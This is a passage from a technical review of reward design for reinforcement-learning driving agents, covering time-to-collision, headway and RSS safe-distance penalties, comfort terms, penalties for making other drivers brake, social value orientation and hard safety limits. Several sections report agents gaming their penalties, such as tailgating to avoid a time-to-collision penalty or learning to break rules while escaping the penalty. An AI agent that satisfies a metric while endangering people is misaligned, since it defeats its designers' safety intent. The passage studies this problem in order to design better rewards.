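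In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues favour time-to-collision (TTC) over headway, because a low TTC always requires an immediate response and a short headway may not. However, a TTC penalty never applies to an agent that tailgates at a constant distance, because the gap isn't closing.

### Counting the car behind

A few rewards also take account of the vehicle behind. The last formula in the table, from *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024), penalises short headways in front of and behind the ego vehicle with equal weight. Its speed reward is 1.5 points multiplied by the share of the speed limit the car reaches.

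In the earlier lorry example, the ego vehicle pulls out at 25 m/s, 12 m in front of a car doing 33 m/s. With a speed limit of 120 km/h, the extra speed adds 0.14 points per step. If the ego vehicle had been following the lorry with a headway of 1.5 s, getting away from the lorry adds another 0.11. But the car behind now has a headway of 0.36 s, which brings a penalty of 0.35, so pulling out reduces the agent's total reward for that step by 0.10 points.

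The gain and the loss are equal when the follower is about 23 m back. A person with a one-second reaction time would then have to brake at about 2 m/s², compared with 8 m/s² in the 12 m cut-in. The agent can still make someone brake, but it has an incentive to avoid the worst cases even if the follower would always prevent a crash.

(The printed formula lacks the minus sign in the exponent, which would make long gaps cost more than short ones. The text describes the version used here.)

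Hu and colleagues tested their agent in two emergencies, a truck cutting in and a leader braking hard. It collided less often than a rule-based planner that used IDM and MOBIL, but had a larger risk penalty and a lower comfort score. They don't separate the risk to the leader from the risk to the follower, so the result doesn't show whether the term for the follower helped.

A safety term can include the car behind without protecting it. *Quadratic Q-network for Learning Continuous Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Li and Chan, 2019) describes an agent trained to merge between two cars. Its safety term, as printed, subtracts 0.01 points for every metre of the combined distance to the cars ahead and behind. This rewards the agent for moving into the gap, but not for leaving room for either car. For a 5 m car in a 40 m gap, the two distances always add up to 35 m, so the penalty is 0.35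 whether the agent merges in the middle or 5 m in front of the car behind. In a shorter gap, the penalty would be smaller.

In an emergency, the interests of the people in the vehicles ahead and behind can conflict, because braking harder makes a front collision less likely and a rear one more likely. *How to Brake?* (2025) penalises low time to collision and short distances to both vehicles, and adds a collision penalty that grows with the speed difference. This gives the agent a reason to brake no harder than it needs to.

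Near-miss penalties for pedestrians seem rare. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers research in CARLA, cites four studies that penalise jerk and one that penalises the agent when a pedestrian enters a safety buffer.

All of these terms measure distances and speeds. A reward can also penalise the follower's braking directly, which the next section covers.

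### The RSS safe distance

TTC gives no warning about a leader that might brake. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a distance that allows for this. It is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for safe driving that they developed at the company Mobileye. The minimum safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction is

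d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ is the rear driver's reaction time
- a is the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b_min is the braking that the rear car will at least manage afterwards
- b_max is the hardest that the front car might brake

The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

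Suppose both cars are doing 30 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car travels 31 m before its driver reacts and another 128 m while braking from 32 m/s. The front car stops in 56 m, so the safe gap is 31 + 128 − 56 = 103 m. If the front car is doing only 24 m/s, as in the 12 m cut-in, it stops in 36 m and the safe gap is 123 m.

RSS therefore classes both cut-ins from the first section as dangerous, including the one 30 m ahead at equal speed, which TTC did not flag. But the 103 m gap it requires is a headway of 3.4 s, nearly twice the German recommendation. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the safe gap falls to 60 m, or 2 s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because extreme values make normal traffic impossible.

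Under RSS, the rear car is responsible for keeping this distance. If the gap becomes too short, the rear car must brake after its reaction time, but the front car has no duty to speed up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that such a duty could contradict the front car's duty to brake for the vehicle ahead of it. Another RSS rule protects the follower by prohibiting reckless cut-ins, but a penalty based only on the distance to the leader doesn't include that rule. Developers can also use RSS as a hard limit on the car's actions instead of as a penalty.

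### Three agents at junctions

*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) turned the RSS distance into a penalty and tested it in CARLA at junctions without traffic lights. The agent chose its speed, up to 6 m/s, and its position in the lane. It trained at seven junctions and was tested at three others, among vehicles and static obstacles in random positions.

The reward has several layers:

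- Endings: a crash costs 25 to 50 points, depending on the ego vehicle's speed, and leaving the road costs 50. Reaching the goal earns 25 or 50.
- Traffic rules: −1 for a violation, such as speeding.
- Progress: up to 1 point per step for distance along the route.
- Driving style: a penalty for straying from the lane centre or from a speed of 4 m/s, with a weight of 0.25.
- Comfort: a penalty on acceleration, jerk and steering rate, with a weight of 0.0625.
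- Risk: a penalty for being too close to a vehicle or obstacle, with the same priority as progress.

The risk penalty for most encounters comes from a "risk field", an ellipse around the other vehicle or obstacle. In the direction of travel, the penalty is

[(gap ÷ r)⁴ + 1]⁻⁴

for a vehicle ahead, where r is the desired gap. The penalty is 1 at contact, 0.78 at half the desired gap and 0.06 at the full gap. One version of the field uses a fixed r of 2 m, and another uses the RSS distance, and each counts for half. With the paper's settings, the RSS distance between two cars at 4 m/s is 4.7 m. For crossing vehicles, a TTC penalty replaces the RSS version. It starts below 7 s and reaches its maximum at 0.7 s. Only the most dangerous neighbour counts at any moment.

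The RSS version's formulas cover a car ahead, an oncoming car and an obstacle, but not a car behind. A following car therefore probably affects the reward only through the fixed 2 m clearance.

Abouelazm and colleagues trained three agents with different rewards. The basic agent's reward covered how an episode ended, rules and progress. The comfort agent's reward added driving style and comfort, and the risk agent's reward included every layer of the reward design. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

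| | Density | Basic agent | Comfort agent | Risk agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives with a collision | 0.5 | 42.5% | 35.5% | 19.6% |
| | 0.75 | 55.6% | 53.9% | 30.5% |
| | 1.0 | 61.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% |
| Drives that left the road | 0.5 | 23.2% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| | 0.75 | 17.7% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| | 1.0 | 16.7% | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| Average speed (m/s) | 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.26 | 3.47 |
| | 0.75 | 2.59 | 3.13 | 3.11 |
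| | 1.0 | 2.42 | 2.91 | 2.78 |

Adding driving style and comfort terms to the reward almost eliminated drives off the road, but the collision rate in the densest traffic stayed about the same. That rate slightly understates the comfort agent's improvement, because the basic agent left the road more often, and a car that leaves the road early can't hit anyone later. In the densest traffic, the basic agent covered 43% of its route on average and the comfort agent 52%. Adjusted for distance, the basic agent had 1.4 collisions per full route and the comfort agent had 1.2, a small improvement.

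The comfort term was also very weak. The penalty for the harshest possible driving was only a sixteenth of the reward for a step at full speed. The experiment therefore shows that a small comfort penalty does little for other road users in dense traffic, but not what a larger one would do.

The risk penalty made much more difference. The 21% average drop in collisions reported in the abstract matches the average gap between the comfort and risk agents in percentage points. In relative terms, the collision rate fell by 38% to 45%. The risk agent lost little speed, driving slightly faster than the comfort agent in light traffic and 4% slower in the densest.

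The risk agent left the road more often than the comfort agent, which Abouelazm and colleagues attribute to a trade-off between keeping a safe distance and finishing the drive. At the highest density, its collisions and road exits together come to 51.6%, compared with 62.7% for the comfort agent, so the extra road exits don't fully account for its fewer collisions. The experiment had no pedestrians, however, and on a real street a car that swerves off the road might hit someone on the sidewalk.

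It is unclear how much of the benefit went to other people, because the collision figures include static obstacles and the paper doesn't report how many collisions were with vehicles. It also doesn't report how often there were near-misses or other drivers braked. The agent is still far from safe, since it crashes in 39% of its drives through a busy junction, at about 10 km/h.

### When smoothness causes crashes

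A comfort penalty can make things worse for others if it discourages an emergency manoeuvre. Tanner (2022), in *Multi-Agent Car Parking using Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of seven simulated cars to park without hitting each other or the parked cars. To make them drive smoothly, Tanner subtracted

(k ÷ τ) × forward speed × turning speed

at each step, where τ is the length of the episode and k sets the strength of the penalty. As k rose, the cars drove and turned more slowly, but they crashed more often. Tanner's explanation is that the penalty made them avoid the sharp turns they needed to escape danger. The crash rates appear only in a graph, so the size of the effect is hard to state.

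Tanner also made the cars larger during training, so that a near-miss counted as a crash. The cars then kept further apart, but fewer of them managed to park. Raising the discount factor, which gives more weight to later rewards, had a clearer benefit. With seven cars, the crash rate fell from 4.41% at a factor of 0.92 to 2.04% at 0.9998, without any new penalty.

The same conflict can arise on the road. In a 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found two papers that penalise hard braking, and they warned that this may make driving less safe. In an emergency, the car needs to brake hard to protect a driver or pedestrian in front of it, even if this is uncomfortable for its passengers.

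A designer can reduce the problem by setting limits that only needlessly rough driving exceeds, but the limits designers choose vary widely. In the CARLA version of the CaRL reward, Jaeger and colleagues penalise braking only above 20 m/s², more than twice what a car can manage on a dry road. In the nuPlan version, the limit is about 4 m/s². The CARLA limit therefore leaves the agent free to make an emergency stop, but also to brake sharply in front of a following vehicle for no reason.

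The effect of a jerk penalty also depends on how it scales with jerk. Zhu and colleagues square the jerk, so a jerk of 1% of the maximum incurs 0.01% of the full penalty. Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, take the fourth root, so the same jerk incurs 32%. This penalizes their agent heavily for any adjustment, but relatively little more for a violent one.

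### Too much caution

Strong penalties for getting close to others can keep a car from making progress, which also affects the people behind it. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025), a system with only safety terms in its reward scored 98.6 for avoiding collisions but made poor progress. Adding progress and comfort terms raised its overall driving score.

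The RSS example shows how much road capacity a longer gap could take from other drivers. At 30 m/s, a lane of 5 m cars would carry about 1,000 cars an hour if every car kept the 103 m gap, and about 1,660 if every car kept the 60 m gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also reject a rule that would let a car change lanes only if nobody else had to adjust. They argue that in most societies a car that followed this rule would block traffic.

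Kumar and colleagues treat the gap a car keeps from the car ahead as a setting that ranges from aggressive to conservative. In their simulations, replacing all the Intelligent Driver Model drivers with learned ones raised road capacity by about 7.5%, but the result depended on the gap settings. A shorter gap reduces delay for the traffic behind but leaves less room for error behind the car ahead, so a single headway term can't give the drivers in front and behind what they would each prefer.

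However, an agent can be cautious without stopping. The risk agent at the CARLA junctions never ran out of time, even though its reward didn't penalize timeouts.

Like CaRL, *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress by penalty factors. The time-to-collision (TTC) factor can fall no lower than 0.1, and the comfort factor no lower than 0.5. The TTC check covers every tracked vehicle and object, and a separate penalty applies when TTC is close to critical. Without that penalty, the agent would still earn a tenth of its progress reward while heading for a near-miss.

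Researchers disagree about how much the exact weights matter. *Driving is a Game* (2025) found that changing them had little effect on a planning system's performance, while removing terms reduced it. Removing the collision terms reduced performance more in scenes with more interaction. But those tests scored the planner's own performance, so changing the weights could still make a large difference to the following vehicle.

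### Satisfying the penalty without driving safely

TTC, headway and distance only approximate safety, so an agent may learn to satisfy the formula and still endanger people. For example, an agent that tailgates at a matching speed gets no TTC penalty. Knox and colleagues object to rewarding a style of driving instead of its results, and their objection applies here.

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), an agent loses 0.1 points for each step its time to collision (TTC) is below a limit, which the training software draws at random between 0 and 10 s. An agent with a limit of 4 s loses the same amount at 3.9 s as at 0.5 s. Once its TTC is below the limit, the penalty gives the agent no reason to back off unless it can raise its TTC above the limit.

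A strict threshold can also leave an agent with almost nothing to learn from. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes simulated drivers with adjustable caution. In an early version, most drivers received no safety label because they had more than 5 m of clearance and a TTC above 6 s, and turning up the caution had no clear effect. The final version made drivers leave more space and give way while keeping 97.9% of the recorded traffic's speed.

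In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) first penalised their agent for failing to brake within a set distance at pedestrian crossings and red lights. The agent stopped too early when the distance was long, but with a shorter distance it learned to break the rules while avoiding the penalty.

They solved this by placing an invisible, zero-length car at the stop line whenever a pedestrian was crossing or the light was yellow or red. The agent then approached the line as if a stopped car were ahead, so the ordinary time-to-collision and headway terms also protected the pedestrian.

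### Letting the passenger choose

Braoui and colleagues built this agent for a simulated taxi whose passenger can ask for a fast or a comfortable ride. Both modes use the TTC and headway curves from Zhu and colleagues, with the TTC limit lowered to 2 s. Comfort mode halves the rewards for speed and for a typical headway, and subtracts the square of the jerk. The penalties for collisions and for breaking traffic rules are the same in both modes.

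They tested each mode in 25 drives on a city road with one lane in each direction.

| | Fast | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 4.5 m/s | 4.4 m/s |
| Average headway | 3.0 s | 6.4 s |
| Average TTC | 5.6 s | 5.5 s |
| Collisions | 0 | 0 |

The taxi's headway to the car ahead was about twice as long in comfort mode, although time to collision (TTC) barely differed. Some of the difference in headway may come from crawling traffic, where even a short gap gives a long headway. There were no collisions, but with only 25 drives per mode, that is weak evidence of safety. The taxi couldn't change lanes, so it couldn't cut in on other drivers in either mode.

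The study has no measurements of the vehicles behind the taxi. A driver stuck behind it would lose about 6 seconds per kilometre if the passenger chose comfort, based on the average speed in each mode.

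## What changes when the reward counts other drivers' interests?

The simplest way to count another driver's interests is to take points from the agent whenever that driver brakes.

### Penalties for making someone brake

Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019), in *Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a car joining a single-lane motorway in SUMO. For every tenth of a second in which the follower brakes, the agent loses

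0.015 × (follower's braking ÷ 4.5 m/s²)

A successful merge earns the agent 1 point, a collision loses it 1 point, and making the car behind brake at 4.5 m/s² for one second loses it 0.15 points.

Because the penalty is proportional to the follower's braking, the total penalty depends only on how much speed the follower loses, at 0.033 points per 1 m/s. The agent loses 0.2 points whether the follower brakes at 6 m/s² for one second or at 2 m/s² for three seconds, although the harder braking is much more dangerous. Squaring the braking in the penalty would make the harder braking count for more.

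Discounting makes the agent hurry, even though the reward has no term for time. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a merge that takes 8 seconds is worth 0.45 points at the start, and one that takes 11 seconds is worth 0.33. Saving three seconds is worth 0.12 points, about the same as the penalty for slowing the follower by 5 m/s halfway through the merge. If the other terms are equal, the agent does better by pushing in whenever this saves it three seconds and slows the follower by less than about 5 m/s.

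Lin and colleagues tested each of their agents on about 19,000 merges. They counted a merge as successful "regardless of braking by the main-road vehicles" and didn't report how hard the followers braked. The agents merged ahead of the follower more than 80% of the time. Lin and colleagues trained all of the agents with the braking penalty, so they had none without it for comparison.

Lin, Xie and Liu (2024) reused the penalty with the same weight in *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*. They measured collision-free merges and average reward, which combines the follower's braking with the other reward terms.

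Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) use a much heavier penalty in *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios*. An agent loses 5 points for making another car brake hard, and 5 or 10 for a collision, depending on who has right of way. It earns 5 to 20 points for getting through the merge safely. In the second stage of training, when all the cars learn together, each sudden brake near the merge point also takes 1 point from their joint reward.

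The researchers then tested several ways of driving one car while the other cars used their fully trained policy. In the table, a "perfect" result means that every car got through without losing points, so no car had forced another to brake hard.

| Method, over 100 scenarios | Success | Perfect | Average speed in perfect runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained agent | 100% | 95% | 17.5 m/s |
| Agent with only the first stage of training | 93% | 64% | 13.8 m/s |
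| IDM with hand-written merging rules | 94% | 57% | 14.5 m/s |
| IDM alone | 80% | 12% | 17.0 m/s |

The car with hand-written rules succeeded 94 times, but in 37 of those merges somebody lost points.

The comparison favours the fully trained agent, since the cars around it drove as it did. Hu and colleagues also didn't train a version without the braking penalties, so the improvement may come from the second stage of training rather than from the penalties. The agent with only the first stage always gave way to main-road traffic, which held up the cars behind it.

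### Average speeds and queues

A penalty on one follower's braking doesn't count the effect on drivers further back. *Towards Robust On-Ramp Merging via Augmented Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Bagwe, Li and colleagues, 2022) includes more drivers by adding points for the average speed in each motorway lane while the agent is merging. The agent therefore earns less if it merges slowly and delays a whole lane. This reward is much less sensitive to a cut-in, because if one driver in ten slows by 6 m/s, the average falls by only 0.6 m/s.

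Average speed is also the measure that led the agents in Pan and colleagues' experiment to block a ramp. Bagwe and colleagues' reward makes blocking less rewarding by penalising the time the agent takes to merge.

*Z-Merge* (Ibork, Won and Das, 2026) penalises queues on the motorway and in the merging lane. The penalty is the logarithm of the total queue length, compressed so that it can't exceed 1. If length is measured in cars, a second car in the queue adds 0.29 to the penalty before weighting, but an eleventh adds only 0.02. Delay matters as much to the eleventh driver as to the second, but the agent has very little reason to spare the eleventh.

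Their reward also penalises gaps of 12 m or less to the new leader or follower. Before the compression, a 12 m gap is penalised as much per step as a collision, and a 6 m gap twice as much. But the penalty for a low time to collision applies only to the leader.

### Social value orientation

Many researchers who want an agent to consider others use social value orientation (SVO), an idea from social psychology. It describes how much weight a person gives to other people's outcomes compared with their own, and expresses this as an angle φ:

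R = cos φ · (own outcome) + sin φ · (others' outcome)

At 0°, an agent is egoistic, meaning its reward counts only its own interests. At 90° the reward counts only others' interests, and at 45° it counts both equally. At a negative angle, the agent gains reward when others lose. Poots's merging agents used angles from 0° to 90°.

In the first section's example, the ego vehicle changes lanes into a 30 m gap and gains 1.0 m/s² of acceleration, while the new follower loses 3.4 m/s². If these are the outcomes and staying in lane scores 0, the lane change scores as follows.

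| φ | Own part | Follower's part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10° | 0.98 | −0.59 | 0.39 |
| 30° | 0.87 | −1.70 | −0.83 |
| 45° | 0.71 | −2.40 | −1.70 |

The agent changes lanes when φ is below about 16°. Dividing the formula by cos φ gives the agent's own outcome plus tan φ times others' outcome, so tan φ is equivalent to the politeness factor in MOBIL. A politeness factor of 0.5 corresponds to a φ of about 27°.

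The same angle can describe very different drivers in two papers, because its effect depends on how the designer calculates the others' part of the reward. If that part is the sum of four neighbours' outcomes, 45° gives each neighbour the same weight as the agent. If it is their average, 45° gives each neighbour a quarter of the agent's weight, and equal weight requires 76°.

The effect also depends on which outcomes the reward counts for other drivers. If it counts only their speed, the agent is rewarded for not delaying them, but a sudden jolt lowers the reward only to the extent that it slows them down.

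Using social value orientation (SVO) doesn't necessarily make a car considerate. In *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) use it to estimate how cooperative other drivers are. The autonomous car's reward covers only avoiding collisions and merging quickly, so the car can use the estimate to find a driver who will give way. The researchers mention that a designer could add other drivers' travel time to the reward.

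### Four cars that make room

In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi and colleagues used SVO to train four cars on a simulated motorway, where 20 other cars were controlled by models of human drivers. Another car controlled this way approached on a ramp and needed a gap to merge. The trained cars used radio to share what they observed, but each made its own decisions.

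Each learned car's reward had two parts. The first covered the car's own speed, distance and smoothness. The second covered the other learned cars and the human-modelled cars, with more weight on nearby human-modelled cars, and included a bonus if the merge succeeded.

The researchers ran 2,000 test episodes of up to 18 seconds each. Most merges failed when all four cars were egoistic. The table shows the results when one or all of the cars were considerate.

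| | One considerate car | Four considerate cars |
|---|---|---|
| Failed merges | 74.4% | 12.2% |
| Episodes with a crash | 74.5% | 12.8% |
| Average distance travelled | 268.5 m | 334.4 m |

In one successful merge, a learned car slowed down and moved left to open a gap, while the other learned cars sped up to make space. Slowing down held up the traffic behind, but on average both learned and human-modelled cars travelled further than when the learned cars were egoistic.

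The crash figures look dramatic because cars in the simulation can't stop on the ramp, so a car that fails to merge hits the barrier at the end. On a real ramp, many of those drivers would stop and wait, and the harm would be delay. Some of the extra distance may also come from crashes cutting fewer drives short.

Toghi and colleagues also designed the traffic so that no car could make room alone, and left out starting positions where merging was too easy or impossible. The simulated human drivers follow with a time gap of only 0.5 s, so their target gap at 25 m/s is 13.5 m. One considerate car might achieve much more among ordinary drivers, who leave longer gaps, than it did in this study.

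The merge bonus had roughly ten times as much effect as the rest of the reward. It belongs to the part of the reward that counts other drivers' interests, so an egoistic car gets nothing when the merge succeeds. The experiment therefore shows that cars learn to let someone in when they get a large bonus for it. It is weaker evidence that rewarding cars for other drivers' speed in general would produce the same behaviour.

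Agents whose reward counts other drivers' interests can still crash. When the researchers compared ways of describing the traffic to these agents, merges failed in 1.7% to 5.0% of episodes, but 8.3% to 10.4% had a crash. So with each description, at least 5% of episodes had a crash without a failed merge. There are no figures for near-misses or how hard the drivers behind had to brake.

In a follow-up, *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022), Valiente, Toghi and colleagues added more varied and aggressive drivers modelled on humans. They also added a filter that blocks high-risk actions, because a trained agent may still choose a dangerous one.

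### Why caring only about others works badly

Both studies report that the best angle lies between 0° and 90°. Toghi and colleagues chose the angle that minimised the average of the crash rate and the failed-merge rate. Since a failed merge is also a crash, this average counts failed merges twice and other crashes once.

An angle between 0° and 90° can be better than either extreme. Suppose a car on the motorway would lose 2 points by letting a car in from the ramp, and the car on the ramp would lose 5 points by waiting. At 0°, both drivers want to go first, and at 90°, both wait for the other to go first.

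The motorway driver prefers to give way when 2·cos φ is less than 5·sin φ, which is true when φ is above 22°. The ramp driver prefers to go when 2·sin φ is less than 5·cos φ, which is true when φ is below 68°. Between those angles they agree that the ramp car should go first, which is the better outcome for the two of them together.

In *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (2021), Peng, Li and colleagues simulated traffic in which every car was a learned agent. During training, they gave each car a random angle between 0° and 90° and let it observe that angle. When they then set every car to the same angle on a simple roundabout, the success rate was highest at an angle between those two extremes.

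They warn that agents trained to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards may accept a lower reward themselves to raise the total, as the cars that blocked the ramp did.

Their method, CoPO, finds the angle automatically. Each car's reward combines its own reward with the average reward of the cars within a certain radius. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The cars drive and update their policy using the combined reward.
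2. The software estimates how a slightly different angle would have changed that update, and whether the change would have raised the average reward of all the cars.
3. It moves the angle in the direction that would have helped.

CoPO also learns how much the angle should vary between cars, so that some can be more considerate than others.

CoPO tunes the angle automatically, so researchers do not have to test many angles by hand. However, the average reward it improves includes only what each car's own reward includes. If no car loses points for having to brake, preventing braking does not directly raise that average. CoPO also tunes the angle for traffic in which every car learns to cooperate, and that angle may not suit a single trained car among human drivers.

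### Giving way to pedestrians

In *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022) applied the formula to a car and one pedestrian on a straight 60 m road. The car's own part of the reward gives it 40 points for reaching the end of the road, takes away 100 for a collision, and includes a penalty that encourages it to hurry. The pedestrian's part gives the car points while the pedestrian crosses in front of it, with more points if the pedestrian walks faster and fewer if the car is very close.

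The researchers trained ten agents, one for each combination of two learning methods and five angles (0°, 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°). In a typical encounter, the agent at 0° sped up so that the pedestrian wouldn't cross, while the one at 80° slowed down early to let the pedestrian cross. The average minimum distance between car and pedestrian increased with the angle.

None of the agents hit the pedestrian in two sets of 1,000 test drives, including a set where the pedestrian ignored the car and walked out. The egoistic agent stopped for a pedestrian who ignored it and sped up to deter one who was paying attention.

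Changing the reward wasn't enough to change the behaviour. When Crosato and colleagues trained agents from the start with their realistic, cautious pedestrian, even those close to 90° drove aggressively. The pedestrian usually waited, so the agents rarely discovered that they could earn points by letting someone cross. The researchers solved this by using a reckless pedestrian, who always crossed, for the first half of training. The agents learned to brake, and those at higher angles then kept braking for the cautious pedestrian.

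The formula shrinks the collision penalty at high angles, because the penalty is in the car's own part of the reward. The penalty for hitting the pedestrian is only about 17 points at 80°, instead of 100, and would be zero at 90°. An agent rewarded only for the pedestrian's crossing speed would then lose nothing by hitting the pedestrian except the crossing points it would miss. A designer could avoid this by leaving the collision penalty out of the weighting, so that it stays the same at every angle.

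### Worse off than what?

If a driver has to slow down, whether the ego vehicle imposed on them depends on what would otherwise have happened. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, make this comparison explicit. Their car is a planner like the one built by Sadigh and colleagues, not a reinforcement learning agent. It minimises

own cost + λ · max(0, person's cost − person's cost in the baseline)

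The person's cost covers safety, speed, comfort and reaching their goal, and λ sets how much courtesy counts. The researchers consider three baselines:

- the car isn't there
- the car does whatever is best for the person
- the car carries on as it was

In simulated lane changes, a higher weight on courtesy (λ) made the car leave a larger gap in front of the human driver, who then braked less. When the human was driving slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind them instead. At a left turn, the courteous car waited for an oncoming driver to pass, while the selfish car turned at once and made that driver brake. The choice of baseline made no difference in these cases, because the human would have kept going under all three baselines.

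It did matter when a person wanted to turn right into the path of the car. Suppose that slowing down costs the car 3 points, and that the person's cost is 2 if they go first and 6 if they wait. With λ = 1, the totals are

| Baseline | Person's baseline cost | Car goes first | Car gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car absent, or helping | 2 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Car carries on | 6 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

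The car gives way under the generous baselines but goes first when the baseline is the car continuing on its way. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulation.

The difference comes from the cut-off at zero. Subtracting a baseline takes the same amount off every plan, so by itself it can't change which plan has the lowest total. Without the cut-off, giving way in the second row would total 3 + (2 − 6) = −1, and the car would give way there too. With the cut-off, the car is penalized for making someone worse off than the baseline but not rewarded for making them better off.

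Choosing a baseline therefore means deciding what the other driver is entitled to. Continuing its current behavior seems a fair baseline for a car that has right of way. It is less suitable for a car that is already tailgating, because continued tailgating would count as leaving the driver in front no worse off.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether people drive courteously. They fitted cost functions to 100 recorded lane changes on a Californian motorway and used them to predict 53 others. When the cost function included the courtesy term, the predicted paths were closer to the real ones, and the cars changing lanes left larger gaps for the cars behind them in the new lane. The cost function without that term already penalised being close to other cars, so the drivers seem to have cared about more than keeping their distance.

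This offers a way to set λ from human behaviour, but the researchers point out that people may want automated cars to be more courteous than human drivers, especially when the cars carry no passengers. They think the right weight is hard to choose.

The formula also covers only one person. In another simulation, an obstacle blocked the courteous car's lane, a person was approaching from the opposite direction, and a third car was waiting behind. With a high enough λ and the helping baseline, the courteous car reversed to block the third car until the person had passed. The total cost did not include the third car's delay.

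The cars in Toghi and colleagues' experiment were similarly selective when their reward counted only the interests of other learned cars. Most merges by the human-modelled car failed, as they did with egoistic cars.

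## Can others be protected by means other than the reward?

The remedies so far penalize harm to others in the reward, so a large enough gain for the agent can still outweigh the penalty. Designers can also forbid some actions, rank safety above progress, cap the harm an agent may cause, or change the drivers it learns from.

### Hard limits

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) argues that a crash penalty can't make crashes very rare without making learning very noisy. Suppose an agent is learning to overtake. A drive without a crash earns between −1 and 1. A crash happens with probability p and loses r points, so crashes lower the average reward by p·r. If p·r is tiny, reckless overtaking scores better than careful driving, so r has to be much larger than 1/p.

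The variance of the reward, a measure of how much it scatters from drive to drive, is then about p·r². For a crash rate of one in a million, even a penalty of a million points gives a standard deviation of 1,000 points, although two drives without a crash differ by at most 2 points. Estimating the average reward to within 0.1 points would take about 100 million drives.

Faster simulators have weakened this argument. The simulator in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) runs 4.4 billion steps an hour, so it could complete 100 million drives of 250 steps each in less than six hours. But for a crash rate of one in a billion, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' example, the same estimate would take about eight months, and training needs many such estimates.

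Their solution is to keep safety out of the learning. The learned part of the system chooses a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to, go ahead of or keep clear of each nearby vehicle. A hand-written planner then finds a path for the next second that fits those choices. The path may never leave the road or come close to where the planner predicts another vehicle will be at about the same time.

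They tried this on a double merge, where traffic from two sides must cross within a short stretch. The reward included the comfort of all the other vehicles. They published videos but no success rates or near-miss counts, and they call the test a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment.

The hard limits prevent contact, but the agent still learns when to make someone else give way. It can, for example, "push" by driving on the lane marking. If it decides to go first, the planner aims to reach the crossing point only half a second before the other vehicle. So whether the agent pushes in considerately still depends on the reward.

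*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework for Safe and Robust Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a safety layer as replacing each individual action the policy proposes with the nearest one whose estimated cost stays within a limit. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², the estimated cost is 0.1 + 0.1 × acceleration, and the limit is 0.2. The layer then reduces the acceleration to 1 m/s². Because the cost estimate is learned, the limit is only as reliable as that estimate.

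Developers of real vehicles use similar checks. PlusAI (2026), which makes self-driving software for trucks, says its system checks the learned policy's proposed paths against basic constraints, such as avoiding collisions, before the truck follows one. A collision check alone might allow the 12 m cut-in from the first section if it predicted that the vehicle behind would brake in time.

### Who is responsible for a rear-end crash?

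Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), whose safe-distance formula appeared earlier as a penalty, can also serve as a hard limit. In their 2017 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues build it on five rules, which in paraphrase are:

1. Don't run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't force others to yield just because you have right of way.
4. Take care where you can't see well.
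5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

Under RSS, two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Which car must respond depends on which distance became unsafe last. If one car was already behind the other and the gap shrank, the rear car must brake. If the cars were in neighbouring lanes and one moved across, that car must stop moving across. A car that doesn't respond properly is responsible for any resulting crash.

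Under the settings used earlier, the safe gap for the 12 m cut-in was 123 m. The ego vehicle would therefore be responsible if the follower hit it from behind. A planner with RSS as a hard limit would not have started the manoeuvre. If the ego vehicle had moved in 130 m ahead and the follower had later closed the gap and hit it, the follower would be responsible.

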